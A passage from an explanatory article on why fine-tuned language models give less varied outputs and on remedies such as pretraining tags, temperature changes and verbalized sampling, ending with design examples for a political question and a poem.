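| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

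Springer and colleagues summarise this as a six times smaller loss of diversity, which is right for the largest model on this test, but for the 1-billion-parameter model the loss was only about 2.3 times smaller. Average scores on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every model size. An AI judge also rated the stories about as good as normal ones even when they were much more varied, though one of the published examples contains the odd phrase "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

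The main obstacle is that the method has to begin in pretraining. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left variety close to the ordinary level. Developers therefore can't apply the method to an existing model, and a new model needs another language model to tag its pretraining data. The experiments also used only small models and stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training could still teach a model to prefer some tags, or to write much the same story whatever the tags are, unless developers protect the tags at that stage too.

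### Why raising the temperature doesn't bring answers back

Users and developers who can't retrain a model can still change how they sample from it, most obviously by adjusting the temperature, T. The model divides its token scores by T before converting them into probabilities, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even.

The required temperature, T, depends on the gap between the scores. Jang and colleagues found gaps above 14 in GPT-4o's scores when they asked it to make random choices. To get a 70–30 split from a gap of 14, T has to satisfy 14 / T = ln(0.7/0.3), so T is about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2, at which the model would still choose the favoured option more than 99.9% of the time.

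A temperature of 17 wouldn't help anyway, because it makes unsuitable tokens more likely as well as sensible alternatives. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens each score 20 below the most likely token. Together they would have about 0.02% of the probability at a temperature of 1, but nearly all of it at 17. Temperature works on individual tokens, so it can change the next word without changing the idea for a poem. In Springer and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature made stories from normally fine-tuned models worse and, beyond a certain point, no more varied.

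Forbidding the usual answer doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of requests.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed as a response to typicality bias, the model writes a list of answers instead of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this prompt: "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might write one joke with a probability of 0.35, another with 0.25, and so on. A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities.

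Asking for a list of jokes works because the model writes each joke with the earlier ones already in the text. Lists of jokes don't usually repeat a joke, so even a model that almost always tells the one about the mugged coffee will rarely tell it five times in a row. The method takes no training, so users can try it themselves, but it uses about five times as much text when the user wants only one joke.

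The best evidence for verbalized sampling in these studies comes from survey questions. Jang and colleagues compared ways of getting GPT-4o to reproduce the American public's answers, and measured the distance from the real results, with 0 being a perfect match. The distance was 0.46 when they had GPT-4o play 100 different people one at a time, and 0.22 when they asked it once for the whole distribution of answers. They found no statistically significant difference between verbalized sampling and the single request. Verbalized sampling therefore works well for matching the distribution of a population's answers, provided the model can accurately estimate what people think.

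Asking a model to state probabilities may not add much to asking it for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, verbalized sampling covered 77.6% of the valid answers and the plain request covered 92.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. Coverage doesn't measure how funny the answers are, but a user who wants variety can reasonably start by asking for ten ideas without probabilities.

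Asking for a list of answers does not recover all the variety that training removed. Springer and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models, with up to 72 billion parameters, for several diverse stories in a single request. The stories varied more than those from separate requests but less than the base models' stories.

### Two prompts

Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory. The developer can aim for a model that sets out the main positions in its first reply and argues either side on request. The developer asks a model for several candidate responses at once, including a case for compulsory voting, a case against it and an overview. At least ten people with different politics rate each set, and the developer keeps all their labels. For the overview, the most useful ratings come from supporters of each position, who can judge whether it presents their side fairly.

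Training on arguments for both sides teaches the model to write either case convincingly. The model doesn't need to match a distribution of stances if its first reply takes no side, and rewarding caution would be harmful when the user has asked for one side. A reward personalised to the user could adjust the length or level of detail, but it shouldn't affect the facts. If a user says that no country has compulsory voting, the model should tell them that Australia does, whichever side they support.

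The poem about an optimistic goldfish needs nearly the opposite treatment. An overview is useless, nobody's beliefs are at stake, and a personal reward can safely learn that one user likes loose rhymes. Without retraining the model, the developer can have the assistant plan five poems with different forms, settings and moods, write one, and save the other plans in case the user asks for another. A developer who can retrain the model could use DivPO with a quality threshold low enough for the looser poem to pass. Raters should then judge the poems in sets of five, because a rater who sees only two at a time won't notice that all five share a setting, such as a small round bowl.
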